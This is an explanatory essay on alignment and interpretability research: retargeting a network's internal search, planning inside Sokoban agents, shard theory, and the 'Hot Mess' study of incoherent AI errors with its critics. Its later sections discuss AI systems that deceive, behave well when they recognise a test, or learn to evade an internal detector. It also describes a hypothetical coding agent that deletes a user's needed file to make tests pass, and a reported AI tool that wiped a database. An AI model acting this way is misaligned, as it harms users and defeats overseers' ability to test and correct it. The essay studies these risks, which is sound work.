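Swapping the target of a network's internal search would solve inner alignment, the problem of getting a system to pursue the target its developers chose, but not outer alignment, the problem of choosing a target that is safe to pursue. Wentworth wouldn't rely on this method for a superintelligent system, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. He also assumes that the network has humanlike concepts and contains a general search whose target can be swapped.

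One commenter on the proposal doubts the second assumption because heuristics take much less computation than search. A network that can do 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten, or a million, so most of its competence would come from the heuristics that generate those plans. If training had tuned these heuristics to the old goal, giving the search a new target would not change which plans they generate.

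Wentworth replies that many heuristics depend on the environment and not on the goal. A*, a standard method for finding routes, gives each partial route a score:

score = distance travelled so far + estimated distance still to go

In a maze, you can estimate the distance to the exit by ignoring the walls and measuring in a straight line, and the same rule still works if someone moves the exit. Another commenter offers the chess program Stockfish as an example of heuristics that don't carry over to a new goal. Its heuristics estimate who will win, so they would be useless if the goal changed to having as many pawns as possible.

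How well retargeting works therefore depends on how much of a network's skill is specific to its goal. The chess network Leela seems closer to Stockfish than to the maze example, because its look-ahead relies partly on mechanisms specialised for particular tactics.

### Editing a plan in Sokoban

The best evidence that researchers can find and change something like a plan comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. A box pushed into a corner is stuck, so a careless early move can make the puzzle unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in model of what its moves do. Its network runs the same three layers three times before every move, and its internal state has a separate position for each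 of the 64 squares.

Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, or that this would never happen. The probes did far better with the network's activity than with the raw board. Together, their predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time, and the network sometimes replaced a route that turned out to be blocked. Making the agent wait five steps before moving made its plans more accurate.

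To test whether the agent used these plans, they designed levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's "never" direction to the squares on the short route, and the direction for the long route's first step to the square where that route begins. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table gives the success rates in per cent for these edits and, for comparison, for the same edits with random directions.

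| Layer edited | Agent's own path | Random directions | Path of a box | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

This is strong evidence that the agent acts on its internal plan. But the edits changed only the route, and the agent still pushed every box onto a target. Wentworth's proposal requires changing the agent's goal, which is a harder test.

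Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues worked out part of the algorithm in a recurrent network that plays Sokoban (*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, 2025). The network stores future moves in particular channels of its state. Its kernels, small sets of weights applied at every square, extend a planned route forwards from a box or backwards from a target. Obstacles produce negative values that spread back along the route and erase its last steps, so that another route can form.

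Each of these kernels looks like a simple local rule, but the network performs a search by applying them repeatedly. Someone who studied each rule separately could miss that the network is planning.

### Many tendencies and no single goal

Shard theory describes a system with no central goal. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) summarises the original version, in which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner explain human values as shards, influences that particular situations activate and that affect decisions. Reinforcement forms these shards. When someone sees a friend smile, for example, the brain's reward system strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to spend time with the friend or tell a joke. *Shard Theory*, a page on the Alignment Forum, applies the same idea to neural networks, where circuits that lead to reward become more likely to activate again on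 similar inputs.

Suppose a coding agent has three such tendencies: to make tests pass (strength 3), to keep the user's files (strength 2), and to do what the latest message asks (strength 2). Usually one action satisfies all three. But suppose the user asks for a quick fix, and the quickest way to make the tests pass is to delete a file the user needs. The first and third tendencies now favour deleting the file, with a combined strength of 5, and the second opposes it with a strength of 2. The agent deletes the file, although none of its tendencies is to delete files. Developers could foresee this only if they knew all three strengths and thought of this situation.

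They could still weaken a tendency once they had found it, but that would change the balance in every other situation where the tendency is active, so they would need to test those too. Shard theory doesn't rule out planning. *Shard Theory* suggests that shards in large networks could be sophisticated enough to negotiate with one another. The theory began as an account of human values, and how well it describes trained networks is an empirical question.

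### Do errors become systematic or incoherent?

A system that competently pursues a wrong goal should fail in the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether AI models fail like this by giving them the same task many times. They split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from run to run. They define error-incoherence as variance divided by error, so it is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake. The table shows invented cases for a question with four options. It uses the Brier score, which is the squared distance between the model's answer and the right one, and is one of several error measures they tried.

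| Answers over many runs | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same wrong option | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| A random option each time | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Right in 90% of runs, otherwise always the same wrong option | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |
| Right in 99% of runs, otherwise always the same wrong option | 0.0002 | 0.0198 | 0.99 |

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models, running each question at least 30 times in nearly all experiments. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, questions about AI safety, and 500 software problems that the models worked on as agents, exchanging up to 250 messages.

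The clearest result was that, on every type of task, errors were more incoherent when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. To check whether harder questions explained this, the researchers split the runs on each question at the median amount of reasoning. The longer runs were about as accurate as the shorter ones but considerably more incoherent.

The results for model size were mixed. On general-knowledge questions, larger Qwen3 models' errors were less incoherent when the questions were easy. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed the same or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small transformers, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate each step of an optimiser minimising a function. Larger transformers reduced bias much faster than variance, so they learned to aim for the minimum sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

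Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. They also think researchers should worry relatively more about training that rewards the wrong thing, because a capable model could learn the wrong target accurately.

### What the critics say

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, LessWrong user RobertM objects that the measure has little to do with coherence in the ordinary sense. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would score as almost completely incoherent, although it hardly ever makes a mistake. In the last two rows of the invented cases, too, the model that is right more often scores as more incoherent. RobertM also argues that the small transformers' bias came from a lack of ability, so it is weak evidence about systems that have the ability but the wrong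 goal. One of the researchers replied that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name for what they measured. Hägele and colleagues have since revised their online summary, which now describes the relationship between incoherence and model intelligence as inconsistent and the result for length as the most robust.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* also questions the result that longer runs vary more. A long chain of reasoning may be able to justify more of the answer options than a short one. Longer runs would then vary more because of the questions, whatever model produced them. Comparing runs on the same question doesn't rule this out.

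RobertM's most serious objection for safety is that the study ignores deceptive systems. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the researchers, answers that a deceptive system would consistently achieve an outcome its developers don't want, so it would show up as bias. This is right if the system acts on its goal every time, but a system that did so in a tenth of runs, always in the same way, would match the third row of the invented cases and score 0.9. A system that behaved well whenever it recognised a test would show no error.

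We also can't tell from the study whether models use algorithms or heuristics. The small transformers were imitating a clean procedure, yet their errors were mostly variance, while the crude cues that language models use to compare quantities produce predictable errors. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* makes the related point that incoherent errors have at least three causes, each needing a different fix.

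### Are systems made of heuristics safer?

Wentworth suggests that a system without a retargetable search might not be very dangerous. The Sokoban network is one reason to doubt this, because its local rules together produce planning. The platform-game agent also reliably went to the wrong place, though it may have been following only a simple habit of going right.

Weak tendencies can also produce a steady result over many steps. Suppose each of an agent's actions independently has a 55 per cent chance of moving it towards some outcome and a 45 per cent chance of moving it away. An observer would learn almost nothing from a single action, but after 1,000 actions there is about a 99.9 per cent chance that the agent has moved towards the outcome overall.

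The software agents that Hägele and colleagues tested show a mild version of this. Their failures varied more in runs with more actions than usual, but those runs scored about as well as the shorter ones. A commenter on RobertM's post gives the human example of Google, which they say is less coherent but far more capable than when it had fewer than ten employees.

Incoherent failures can do damage too. Hägele and colleagues cite a 2025 report of an AI coding tool that wiped out a company's database.

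### Are clean algorithms easier to inspect?

A general search might be simple to describe even if its goal is not. The Sokoban network's search starts from boxes and targets that anyone can see on the board. A system that acts in the wider world would need a much more complicated goal, expressed in concepts that people may not share. Wentworth himself expects that developers would have to write the goal they want in the network's internal language.

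A search may also call itself on smaller problems. To reach a distant goal, it might search for a way to get money, and then for a way to get a job. An inspector who found one of these smaller searches could mistake a temporary subgoal for the final goal. A deceptive system might also represent the developers' objective very clearly, because it has to model that objective to appear to pursue it. Finding the objective with a probe would therefore not show that the system was pursuing it.

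### Detecting deception and trusting tests

If a model's deception came from one search with a hidden goal, a detector might need to find only a few representations, such as that goal or a plan to mislead the developers. The model would use the same representations in many situations, so a detector built on a few known cases could work on others.

If deception came from many separate tendencies, such as agreeing with users, hiding mistakes and writing whatever earned reward, it might leave no common trace in the network. A detector trained on flattery could then miss a false report of a successful test. Developers would need examples of each kind of deception, and could not be sure they had thought of every kind.

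Testing a sample of cases can miss rare errors, whether a network uses clean algorithms or heuristics. If a model makes no serious errors in 3,000 randomly chosen cases, developers can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate on such cases is below about 0.1 per cent. At a million uses a day, that still allows up to about 1,000 serious errors daily. The bound also holds only if the test cases resemble real use. Testing the platform-game agent only on levels with the coin on the right would never have revealed its mistake. A random sample may also contain few inputs on which a network's heuristics conflict.

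Repeating each case 30 times helps to find unstable behaviour but can miss rare answers. A harmful answer that appears in 1 per cent of runs would be missing from all 30 about 74 per cent of the time.

Showing that a model is safe by looking inside it takes more evidence than showing that it is dangerous. One plan to deceive, confirmed by an intervention, is enough to show danger. To show safety, an inspector would have to rule out any dangerous goal, or combination of rules that acts like one, anywhere in the network. Explanations tend to leave out rare cases, and the proofs and estimates that could cover them don't yet work on language models. A finding of no dangerous goal in a current language model therefore applies only to what the inspectors searched, and it should come with a list of the inputs, parts of the network and kinds of goal they covered.

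### One safeguard among several

Some researchers have responded by setting more modest goals for interpretability. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, first author of the 2023 study of modular addition, describes his team's move to a "more pragmatic vision". One influence on him was the case of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests but had detected that it was being tested. Nanda credits Anthropic's interpretability researchers with influential work on this awareness. Researchers don't need a complete account of how a model works to investigate the narrow question of whether it represents its situation as a test.

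The commenter who doubted Wentworth's second assumption prefers methods that still benefit from weak interpretability tools, such as debate, where two AI systems argue against each other. A debater that could only point to particular active neurons in its opponent might still show that the opponent was considering how to make a pathogen. Retargeting a search can't use such partial information.

Several imperfect safeguards are much stronger together only if they fail on different cases. Suppose a behavioural test and an internal detector each miss 20 per cent of dangerous models. Together they miss 4 per cent if their misses are independent, but still 20 per cent if they miss the same models. An internal detector is valuable because it may find signs of danger in the activity of a model that behaves well during tests. But if developers train a model until the detector stops flagging it, the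 model may learn to avoid detection without changing its behaviour in use.
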